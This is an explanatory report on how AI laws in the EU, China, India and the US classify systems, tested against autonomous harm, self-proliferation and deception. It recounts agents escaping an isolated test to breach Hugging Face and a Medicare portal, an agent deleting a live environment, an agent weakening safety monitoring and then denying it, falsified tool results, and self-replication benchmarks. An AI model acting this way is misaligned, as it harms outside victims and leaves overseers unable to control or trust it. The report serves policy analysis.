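# What AI regulations miss when they classify systems by delivery mode, purpose, compute, capability or autonomy

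## How AI classifications work, and three risks to test them with

Most laws on artificial intelligence sort AI products into classes and set different rules for each, from an outright ban to no obligations at all. Five criteria for sorting them recur in legislation and policy: delivery mode (how a product reaches its users), purpose (what it is for), training compute (how many arithmetic operations were used to train it), capability (what it can do) and autonomy (how far it acts without a person directing each step).

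The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the best-known example. The European Commission's published Q&A on the Act describes four levels. The Act bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems, such as some of those used in border control, must meet a list of requirements before they go on sale. Chatbots and a few other products have transparency requirements, so a chatbot must disclose that it is not human. All other systems, estimated at 85% of the total when the Act was first proposed, have no obligations under it.

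### Why lawmakers classify

The usual reason for setting thresholds is to keep regulation proportionate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group that advised California's governor, defines a threshold as a rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Such rules are common in other fields. The Federal Reserve supervises American banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in assets, and firms with under $500,000 in yearly revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties. Thresholds also let a regulator with limited staff focus on a few firms.

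Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, traces the requirements for a good legal definition to higher law, which limits how lawmakers can draw these lines. A definition that covers harmless cases violates the EU's principle of proportionality, under which Union action may not go beyond what its objectives require. A vague definition violates legal certainty, since people must be able to work out what the law requires of them; American courts reach a similar result through the vagueness doctrine. A definition that leaves out cases it should cover makes the law less effective. Schuett adds that, as a matter of good drafting, officials should be able to apply the definition easily, using information they normally have, and it should still work as technology advances.

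These demands conflict, because a number is precise and easy to apply but soon goes out of date, while a phrase such as "advanced AI" stays current but is vague. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) reviews existing classifications and finds three basic designs: a yes-or-no test of whether something counts as AI, a ranking by risk, and a grid that weighs several dimensions together. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses roughly the third design. Companies need clarity too. In earlier interviews, two of the same researchers found that firms without a procedure for deciding what falls in scope often could not list the AI systems they had.

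### The five parts of a class

Every regulatory class has five parts: the property observed, the cut-off, the time of observation, the party that declares the result, and the duties that follow. They are easiest to see in a simple example from outside AI.

Take a urinary catheter sold in the EU. The property is how long the maker intends it to stay in the body without interruption. The cut-offs, set out in the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on classification of medical devices* (2021), are 60 minutes and 30 days. (A revision in April 2026 consisted mainly of clarifications, according to NSF's *Revised MDCG classification and borderline guidance* (2026), and concentrated on other rules.) The duties grow with the class, as that guidance and the European Commission's *Medical device classification* explain:

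| Intended continuous use | Class | Check before sale | Safety reporting after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 minutes | I | The maker's own declaration; an outside body checks sterility if the catheter comes sterile | A report that authorities can request |
| 60 minutes to 30 days | IIa | Assessment by an outside body | An update at least every two years |
| Over 30 days | IIb | Assessment by an outside body | An update at least every year |

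The manufacturer declares the device's class before sale and must record the class and the reasons for it in the product's technical file. If the outside assessor disagrees, a national authority can settle the dispute. The class depends on intended use, so a short-use catheter does not move into a higher class if a nurse accidentally leaves it in place for a week. The manufacturer must assess the device again only if normal clinical practice shifts enough to change the intended purpose.

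The guidance also counts immediate replacement as continued use, so a maker can't stay in the lowest class by telling hospitals to swap the catheter for an identical one every 50 minutes. The cut-off therefore depends on how time is counted as well as on the number of minutes.

The moment of observation, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls "determination time", is harder to choose with AI. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but a model must exist before anyone can test it, and its effects on society can be measured only after release. Waiting for better information limits what a law can require. If a developer learns only after release that a law applies, the law can hardly require careful handling of training data.

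Self-declaration is riskier when no assessor checks it. The California working group points to New York, where companies decided for themselves whether an AI rule covered them. The result was widespread "null compliance", in which companies published nothing and outsiders could not tell whether they were breaking the rule or were not covered by it.

### Models, systems, and who answers for them

Unlike a catheter, an AI product has layers, and lawmakers have to choose which layer to observe. The AI model is the trained network. The AI system is one or more models together with the interface, tools and instructions that make them usable. EU law makes the same distinction. In a passage that the European Commission quotes, the AI Act's preamble states that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface.

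The boundary between AI models and AI systems is not always clear. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" (a model that can do many different tasks and go into many different products), but not "AI model" alone. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) collected 83 definitions of systems and related terms and 43 of models, and traced much of the confusion to the OECD's successive wordings. They propose that the model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. The standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, and any database the product searches for answers, would belong to the system.

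The distinction between a model and the system built around it matters for software that acts. A language model produces text, so if it writes a command to delete a file, nothing happens until another program runs the command. Sun and colleagues write that the capacity to act "resides in the system, not in the model". The same model can be unable to take any action in one product and able to spend money in another. A Chinese court has already considered this distinction in convicting the developers of the app AlienChat of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them rather than with the underlying model because components they had built around the model had led it to produce the material.

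An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal with limited human direction. The European Commission says that agents are not a separate category under the AI Act and that the Act's definitions of system and general-purpose model are sufficient to cover them.

The Act also divides responsibility between two main parties. The provider develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. A bank that buys a customer-service chatbot is a deployer, and the software firm that built it is the provider. A company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name for its own use is both.

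### Three risks

Three kinds of conduct are a demanding test for any classification. The definitions below describe what the system does, so they apply whether or not an AI system can want or intend anything.

*Harmful autonomous action* occurs when an AI system takes a step that damages people, property or other computer systems, and no person chose that step. An example is an agent that deletes a customer's only backup after an engineer tells it to free some disk space. If a criminal tells an agent to attack a hospital's network, the attack falls outside this category because a person chose it. The category overlaps with "loss of control". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines that term as covering systems that people cannot reliably correct or shut down, that resist oversight, or that repeatedly improve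 themselves. The deleted backup would not meet that definition if the engineer could stop the agent a second later, even though the customer would still have lost the data.

*Self-proliferation* means that an AI system obtains resources, such as computing power or money, and runs copies of itself without authorisation. A cloud service that starts a thousand copies on its operator's orders is not self-proliferating. To make a fully independent copy, an agent needs the model's parameters, either from its developer's computers or from a public source. In a borderline case, the agent copies only its surrounding program, which still calls the model through the developer's online service. The developer can cut off such a copy once someone notices it.

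*Deceptive behaviour* means that an AI system causes people to hold false beliefs about its actions, abilities or aims. For example, an agent might report that a test succeeded when it never ran the test, or perform worse on an evaluation than it could. Giving the wrong date for a battle is an ordinary error, because it concerns the world rather than the system. The definition covers apparently honest mistakes in self-description as well as behaviour that looks strategic. That breadth seems worth accepting, because a regulator who relies on the false report is misled either way.

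All three risks require both a capability and a propensity, meaning a tendency to use that capability. A system may be able to copy itself but never do so, so evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the other.

### Four ways a class can miss a risk

A law can sort AI systems exactly as its drafters intended and still not cover these risks. This can happen in four ways.

**The property does not track the risk.** Schuett points out that some definitions of AI refer to systems that achieve their goals, which would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, even though that car most needs regulation. Proxies have the same weakness. Training compute does not measure how widely people use a model, which is one reason the California working group would use it, if at all, only as a first filter. Test scores can also mislead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes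 that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general benchmarks.

**The property changes after someone observes it.** The class then describes a product that no longer exists. More often with AI, the observed property stays the same while the system's behaviour changes. A developer can give a finished model new tools, or let it compute for longer on each task, without changing its training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing rules based on training compute and found none that attaches a duty to inference, the computing a model does each time it runs. Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" can trigger a new assessment, but only for high-risk systems. For other systems, the European Commission says that later evolution has in principle no legal consequences.

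**The property may be impossible to observe reliably.** Outsiders can sometimes repeat a safety test, but checking a training-compute figure may require access to the developer's computer-use records, and the size of a training dataset may be impossible to verify. Companies also have a motive to seek the classification that suits them, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the gaming of thresholds and definitions among the weaknesses of classification schemes. Unlike a catheter, an AI system may also distort the measurement by behaving deceptively.

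**The duties do not address the risk.** This can happen even when a system is classified correctly. A chatbot that tells users it is a machine has met its transparency duty, but the disclosure does nothing to stop it from copying itself to another server. Schwab and colleagues offer some evidence that this mismatch is common. They examined twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, so their sample excludes the United States and China. Prohibitions in these jurisdictions address what a person or firm does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

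Fixing one of these failures can worsen another. Training compute is known early and is fairly easy to count, but it is a very indirect measure of actual harm. Replacing it with observed impact would measure harm much more directly, but too late to prevent it.

### The test agent

To compare the criteria fairly, we can apply each one to the same product. The test agent is a hypothetical general coding agent. A user describes a software task in ordinary language, and the agent writes code, runs commands on a computer, reads the results and continues until it judges the task finished. It can also rent computing from cloud companies when a job is too large for the machine it started on.

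Its underlying model is a general-purpose AI model trained with 4 x 10^25 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). That is four times the EU's threshold for presuming that a model is capable enough to fall under its strictest duties for general-purpose models. It is less than half the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models.

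The agent's history has three stages. At first, only the developer's employees use it, on the company's internal software. Later, the company sells access through an online interface, where customers send tasks and receive results while the model stays on the company's servers. Finally, the company publishes the model as open weights, so anyone can download, run and change the trained parameters. It publishes only the model, so whoever downloads it has to supply the tools for running commands and renting computing, and decides which limits to put on them.

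The published parameters are the same ones the employees used at the start, and the training compute is still 4 x 10^25 FLOP. But at first only a few people inside one company could remove a safeguard, and now anyone with the hardware to run the model can.

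## Observed cases of autonomous harm, self-proliferation and deception

Harmful autonomous action is the best documented of the three risks. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, and in the most serious case the victim's findings match the developer's. Examples of deceptive behaviour are common but harder to interpret. The evidence for self-proliferation comes from tests of its separate steps and from one real breach in which agents carried out some of those steps.

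In laboratory tests, researchers usually instruct the system to attempt the dangerous action, so a success shows that the system can do it but reveals little about how likely it is to try without being told to. Incidents involve behavior nobody asked for, but the public often has only the developer's account of what happened. Several of the 2026 cases have features of both, because the agents were running inside a company's own tests or training but harmed outsiders.

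### How long a task agents can finish

An agent that can complete only two-minute tasks has little opportunity to do damage before someone checks on it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, provides the best-known measure of how far agents have moved beyond that. METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model would succeed half the time.

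For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or security to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In the simplest version, the logarithm of the model's odds of success is a − b log t, where t is the human time and a and b are fitted for each model. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the odds are even. The expression equals zero there, so t = e^(a/b).

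The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can run unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

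Time horizons have grown quickly. In early 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

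*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Progress has continued on work that a computer can check, where METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

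Outside statisticians and commentators have found weaknesses in METR's exact time horizon figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AIs barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

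A bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data OpenAI and Google released about use inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

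These are good reasons to doubt that agents can replace office staff, but weaker reasons to doubt that they can break into computers. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Attacking a computer is often similar, since the agent can see at once whether a password or a command worked.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, and that it could not identify the model behind the agent. Five days later, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had attributed the breach to one of its own models. OpenAI staff gave more details in a talk at a security conference in August, which Forlini's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) covered for Fortune. OpenAI published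 a technical report later that month. The talk and the report differ on some dates; those below come from the report.

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The company had turned off certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. On 8 July, agents got out of the environment through a flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test tasks and went looking for them.

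Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used flaws in Hugging Face's software and login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online to run commands on 41 of the company's production server workers. They also copied four private code repositories and some private data. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrative access across several clusters. Nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face as a target, so the breach meets the definition of harmful autonomous action even though people had given the agents a hacking test.

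Two models took part. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Only a small number of staff used it, and OpenAI says it never intended to release the model. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is similar in scale and which OpenAI sells to customers. During the test it ran without the filters and some of the safeguards that customers get. One GPT-5.6 agent repeated an attack that had already worked and ran code on a Hugging Face server. Others read or copied small amounts of protected data.

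In July, Axios quoted OpenAI calling the main model "pre-release", which suggests a product on its way to market, but the August report calls it a research prototype. The report also mentions a separate episode on 19 July, in which agents running another internal model used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems. That model belonged to the same family as OpenAI's next product, Astra, though its later training was different.

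OpenAI had had warnings since the spring. On 8 May an agent in a training run needed internet access to finish a spreadsheet task and tried to get it by attacking the package service. Within a week agents were leaving notes for one another there. One read: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By 26 May some had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity brought the service down, and investigators found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, but the agents escaped again a day later.

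OpenAI discovered its part in the breach only after a further alarm on 19 July. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the agents had stored files. Both companies traced the intrusion, Hugging Face as the victim and OpenAI as the developer, so the basic facts do not depend on OpenAI's word alone.

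OpenAI shut down the test, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reviewed the agents' behaviour, and METR has published its own investigation. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune he could not see why leading developers weren't already analysing their agents' logs.

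The innocent explanation is that the agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI calls their actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations", and argues that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the activity. The published timeline can be explained without any wish to harm Hugging Face. This lowers the estimate of how often the same model would attack someone during ordinary work, but not of how likely a persistent agent is to do so when its task is blocked, as happened to the agents on 8 May while they were working on a spreadsheet.

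### Medicare, Kiro and OpenAI's other published cases

A breach in Australia is harder to blame on a hacking test, because the agent's task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the safeguards that public models usually have tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

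OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted anything. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

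The harm was small, but nobody outside OpenAI could act on the breach for almost three months. The company had documented it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed an agency inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff noticed the message a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that Albanese complained OpenAI had taken too long.

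By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. The cases are good evidence that such conduct recurs, but comparing their number with the billions of runs is not a reliable measure of how often it happens. The count includes only cases that OpenAI had found, understood and chosen to publish, and the company had missed the meaning of the June alarm while the agents were still active.

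All of this happened in systems that OpenAI was using internally. Kiro, the coding agent involved in an outage at Amazon, was already a product. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers in Amazon's cloud division had let Kiro change a live system the previous December, and that the agent had decided to delete the environment and rebuild it. The outage lasted 13 hours in one region and interrupted a tool that customers use to track their cloud spending.

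Amazon disputed the newspaper's interpretation. It attributed the outage to user error, because an engineer's role had broader permissions than it should have, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The permissions explain why the agent could make the deletion, but not why it chose to, and according to the Financial Times, no person made that choice. Kiro is weaker evidence than the Hugging Face case because less information about it is public, but it is closer to the risk most companies will face, which is that an agent with ordinary access makes a bad choice during routine maintenance.

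### Self-proliferation, step by step

Researchers rarely test self-proliferation from start to finish, since a successful test would release an uncontrolled system. They break it into steps and test each in a closed environment. The standard example is by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025), of the UK's AI Security Institute, in *RepliBench*. It has 86 tasks in 20 families, covering four steps:

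| Step | What an agent has to do | Results in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain resources | Get money and rent computing, passing identity checks where a seller requires them | Models could rent cloud machines but struggled with identity checks |
| Obtain the weights | Copy the model's parameters out of the place where its developer keeps them | Models succeeded against simple security |
| Replicate | Install and start a working copy on another machine | Models could write programs that spread themselves |
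| Persist | Keep the copy running for a long time | Models struggled to set up robust, lasting deployments |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, passed 15 of the benchmark's 20 families, and 9 of the 20 when the researchers counted only the hardest version of each task. To pass, a model needed a better-than-even chance of at least one success in ten attempts. This bar is generous because, if attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only 7% of single tries has about a 52% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.93^10). An agent trying to steal weights from an alert company might not get ten tries. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, but were improving fast.

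They were right about the speed. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests at about 60%, up from about 5% in 2023. The Institute still thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a system would have to complete many steps in a row undetected. For example, an agent that had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps, and could not retry, would complete all four in about 13% of attempts. Tests can also understate what a model can do, for reasons covered in the discussion of measured capability.

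Open weights remove one of the hardest steps in self-replication, which is obtaining the weights. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) gave agents built on two downloadable models access to the machine they ran on and told them to replicate. The agent built on Meta's Llama 3.1 produced a separate running copy in five of ten trials, and the one built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 did so in nine of ten. The agents did not have to steal anything, buy computing or overcome an opponent, so the experiment tested little beyond installing software. But the test agent in its last stage is in roughly the same position, because whoever runs it already has the weights and can give it the tools to rent computing.

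The Hugging Face breach makes some of the 2025 results look outdated. Agents gained control of someone else's computing resources, kept a channel open for sending commands to them, and found a new way out within days of OpenAI's repairs in early July. RepliBench found the clearest weaknesses at two steps, obtaining resources and persisting, and these agents did both in the real world against defended systems.

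The breach was still not self-proliferation. OpenAI's account of what the agents took from Hugging Face lists credentials, private data and source code. It describes no agent copying its own weights out of OpenAI or running a copy of itself on the machines it had captured. The agents in OpenAI's timeline came from training and evaluation runs that the company had started, although Fortune's article describes the model as having "spun out multiple iterations of itself". The agents also depended on OpenAI's computers to run the model, so the company could halt them by shutting the model down, which would not have stopped a copy running on stolen weights.

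Agents have therefore not been observed stealing weights from a well-defended developer, or completing all the steps together, undetected, outside a laboratory. The breach offers only limited reassurance that weights are safe from theft, because agents gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Afterwards, the company moved the research model's weights to restricted storage and began changing the keys that protect them.

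### False reports by AI systems

The most direct recent example of deception comes from OpenAI. ABC News reported that on 20 October 2026 the company described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the conduct could be "benign", the result of an agent persisting too hard with its task, but also said it had no satisfying explanation.

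An agent may falsely deny an action because it no longer has a record of it. A model answers questions about its earlier actions from the text in its context window, and if the record has dropped out of that text, the model may guess. Investigators can check whether the record was still available when the agent answered. If it was, lost context is a much less likely explanation. The denial counts as deceptive behaviour under the definition used here in either case.

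Developers' system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests and safeguards, show that smaller false reports are routine. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model occasionally falsified the results of tools that had failed or returned something unexpected. In its August 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI judged 2.1% of the model's reasoned responses deceptive across a large sample of conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, down from 4.8% for its predecessor o3. Such responses include false claims to have completed a task, though most would do little harm.

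Training can reduce the behaviour, at least in tests. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports how often models took "covert actions", such as withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. After training on written principles against such conduct, o3's rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. Part of the fall may have occurred because the models suspected they were being tested. The trained models mentioned this possibility more often in their reasoning, and the study found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were in a test.

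The same problem had grown by 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and had worked on the covert-action study, examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. According to Anthropic's card, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often remarked that it appeared to be in a test. A low rate of deception in tests is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently with customers, while a model that gives false reports even during a test has shown that it is capable of deception.

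Undetected cheating on tests also misleads evaluators about a system's abilities. METR checks its time-horizon runs for agents that scored highly without doing the task, first with automated searches and then with human reviewers. Cheating can spread among groups of agents, as the discussion of autonomy will explain.

The Hugging Face breach provides less evidence of deception than its drama suggests, because the definition of deceptive behaviour concerns what people believe and the agents' tricks fooled machines. The agents forged access tokens and, in one attack on OpenAI's own systems, stored their content under the name of a trusted file. Their early notes to one another were in plain English and stored where OpenAI's staff could read them, but for weeks the people responsible for incident response did not understand what they meant.

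## Classification by delivery mode

OpenAI sold one of the two models behind the Hugging Face breach to customers and says it never intended to release the other. Many AI laws treat the two models differently, because the duties begin when a company supplies something to someone else. The delivery mode may be a product for sale, an online service, a device with AI built in or a set of published weights. A company can also use a model itself and supply nothing.

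Classification by delivery mode comes from product safety law, where it suits most goods. A faulty toaster can't start a fire in a customer's home until the customer has it, so the sale is a sensible time to check it. AI rules in Europe, China, India and the United States all use a version of this idea, but they differ on which kinds of delivery count.

### The EU's two triggers

The EU AI Act has two main triggers. "Placing on the market" means making an AI system or a general-purpose AI model available in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, whether or not the company charges for it. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer or for the supplier's "own use in the Union". A software firm that sells a recruitment tool places it on the market, while a bank that builds a similar tool for its own staff puts it into service.

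Delivery works as a gate here. Once a product has passed through it, other criteria, mainly purpose and training compute, determine the duties.

The second trigger covers only AI systems. For general-purpose models, the Act mentions only placing on the market, and this difference causes most of the difficulty over internal use. In its guidelines for providers of such models, the Commission interprets "placing" broadly to include offering a model through an online interface, uploading it to a public repository and building it into a phone app.

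The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions. It also exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, and this exemption continues after use begins.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, interprets the Act's scientific exception narrowly, drawing on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH separates small, controlled scientific work from research aimed at a product. By analogy, training a deliberately flawed model to see whether the flaw survives safety training would be science. Using an agent to make a company's chips run more efficiently would be product research, and the Act could apply to the agent. Pistillo accepts that neither scale nor purpose separates the two cleanly. The Large Hadron Collider is an enormous scientific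 project, and a discovery about how networks learn may soon be used in a product.

Article 2(12), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules. Open-source general-purpose models get a narrower exemption, which excludes models with systemic risk. Their providers can skip some technical documentation but still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, two duties that the French consultancy inno3 discusses in *Open Source and AI*.

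### Public services and devices in China

China's main rules on generative AI depend on whether a service reaches the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A company with no app of its own can still be covered if it supplies its service through a programming interface. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment and an algorithm filing.

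This trigger is narrower than the EU's. A Chinese bank's private assistant for its own analysts would fall outside the Measures, while a European bank's equivalent would meet the EU trigger under "own use". Restricted releases are harder to classify. In April 2026, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported that Anthropic was refusing to release its Mythos model publicly until it had adequate safeguards, and that OpenAI planned to supply a similar model to only a small set of companies. Supplying a single European business can count as making a model available in the EU, but it is much less clear that a few selected companies are "the public" under the Chinese Measures.

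China has added separate rules for AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or emotional support. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the December 2025 draft covered services offered to the public that imitate human personality and ways of communicating. It excluded companies' in-house use and products for users overseas. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other authorities adopted the final measures on 10 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) reported that they took effect on 15 July.

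Under the final rules, a provider must assess the service's safety and report to the provincial cyberspace authority before launch. It must do so again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. By the second assessment, the provider has real users to observe. User thresholds suit emotional dependence, which grows with the audience, but they don't suit harms such as an agent breaking into a hospital's network, which can happen with one user or none.

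On 8 May 2026, three Chinese government bodies published GB/Z 177-2026, the country's first national standards for grading the intelligence of AI consumer devices. SESEC's *AI Terminal Intelligence Grading Standards Published for Consumer Products* (2026) describes a series of nine parts in a "2+N" structure, which officials finished in under a year. CGTN's *China unveils new national standards for AI terminal intelligence grading* (2026) presents the stated aim as standardising a booming hardware market. The "Z" marks the series as guidance, so manufacturers are not legally required to follow it.

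The official criteria for the highest grade, L4, are unfinished, but the trade outlet Leikeji describes it as covering devices that work together on their own and notice what a situation calls for. An earlier industry report proposed an L5 for devices that could place orders and make payments without the user's confirmation, but the final standard omits it. The scale therefore leaves out the behaviour that matters most for harmful autonomous action. A device's grade could also go out of date quickly if the device relies heavily on a model on a remote server, because the company can replace that model without touching the device.

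### India's intermediaries

One of the main categories in India's Information Technology Act of 2000 is the "intermediary", which receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of someone else, or provides a service relating to that record. The Act's examples include internet providers, search engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafes. Under Section 79, an intermediary can avoid liability for other people's content if it exercises due diligence and does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or alter what it contains.

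A chatbot fits this category poorly because the user supplies a question, but the answer is new text that no third party wrote. The government's India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 question how the definition applies to systems that generate data from prompts, or even autonomously, and conclude that Section 79 would not protect many of them. The guidelines recommend amending the Act to clarify how it classifies AI systems, what obligations follow and who is liable. Otherwise, their strategy relies mainly on existing laws and sector regulators.

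A company that is not an intermediary loses the legal protection that intermediaries have, which may expose it to more lawsuits. But it may also have fewer preventive duties, because due diligence is a duty of intermediaries. If an agent deletes a customer's database, a court could still award damages under other law, but nobody would have had to test the agent beforehand.

In February 2026 the government amended the intermediary rules made under the Act, but not the Act's definition. The amendment requires intermediaries whose tools can create realistic synthetic images, audio or video to label the results. It also gives intermediaries three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an official order. The amendment implies that at least some providers of generative tools are intermediaries, but it doesn't specify which ones. It concerns content that people could mistake for a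 real person or event, which doesn't include a coding agent's commands, however destructive.

### Release in the United States

The US federal scheme is tied to release more directly than any of these. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that a licensing system has emerged in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

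A voluntary scheme backed by coercive powers is hard for companies to predict. In Axios's *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), investors and executives said they wanted rules, not case-by-case decisions about access. Mark Pincus, who has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but called the current position "a moving target". The rules have stayed unclear, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reports that officials would not disclose how the framework works.

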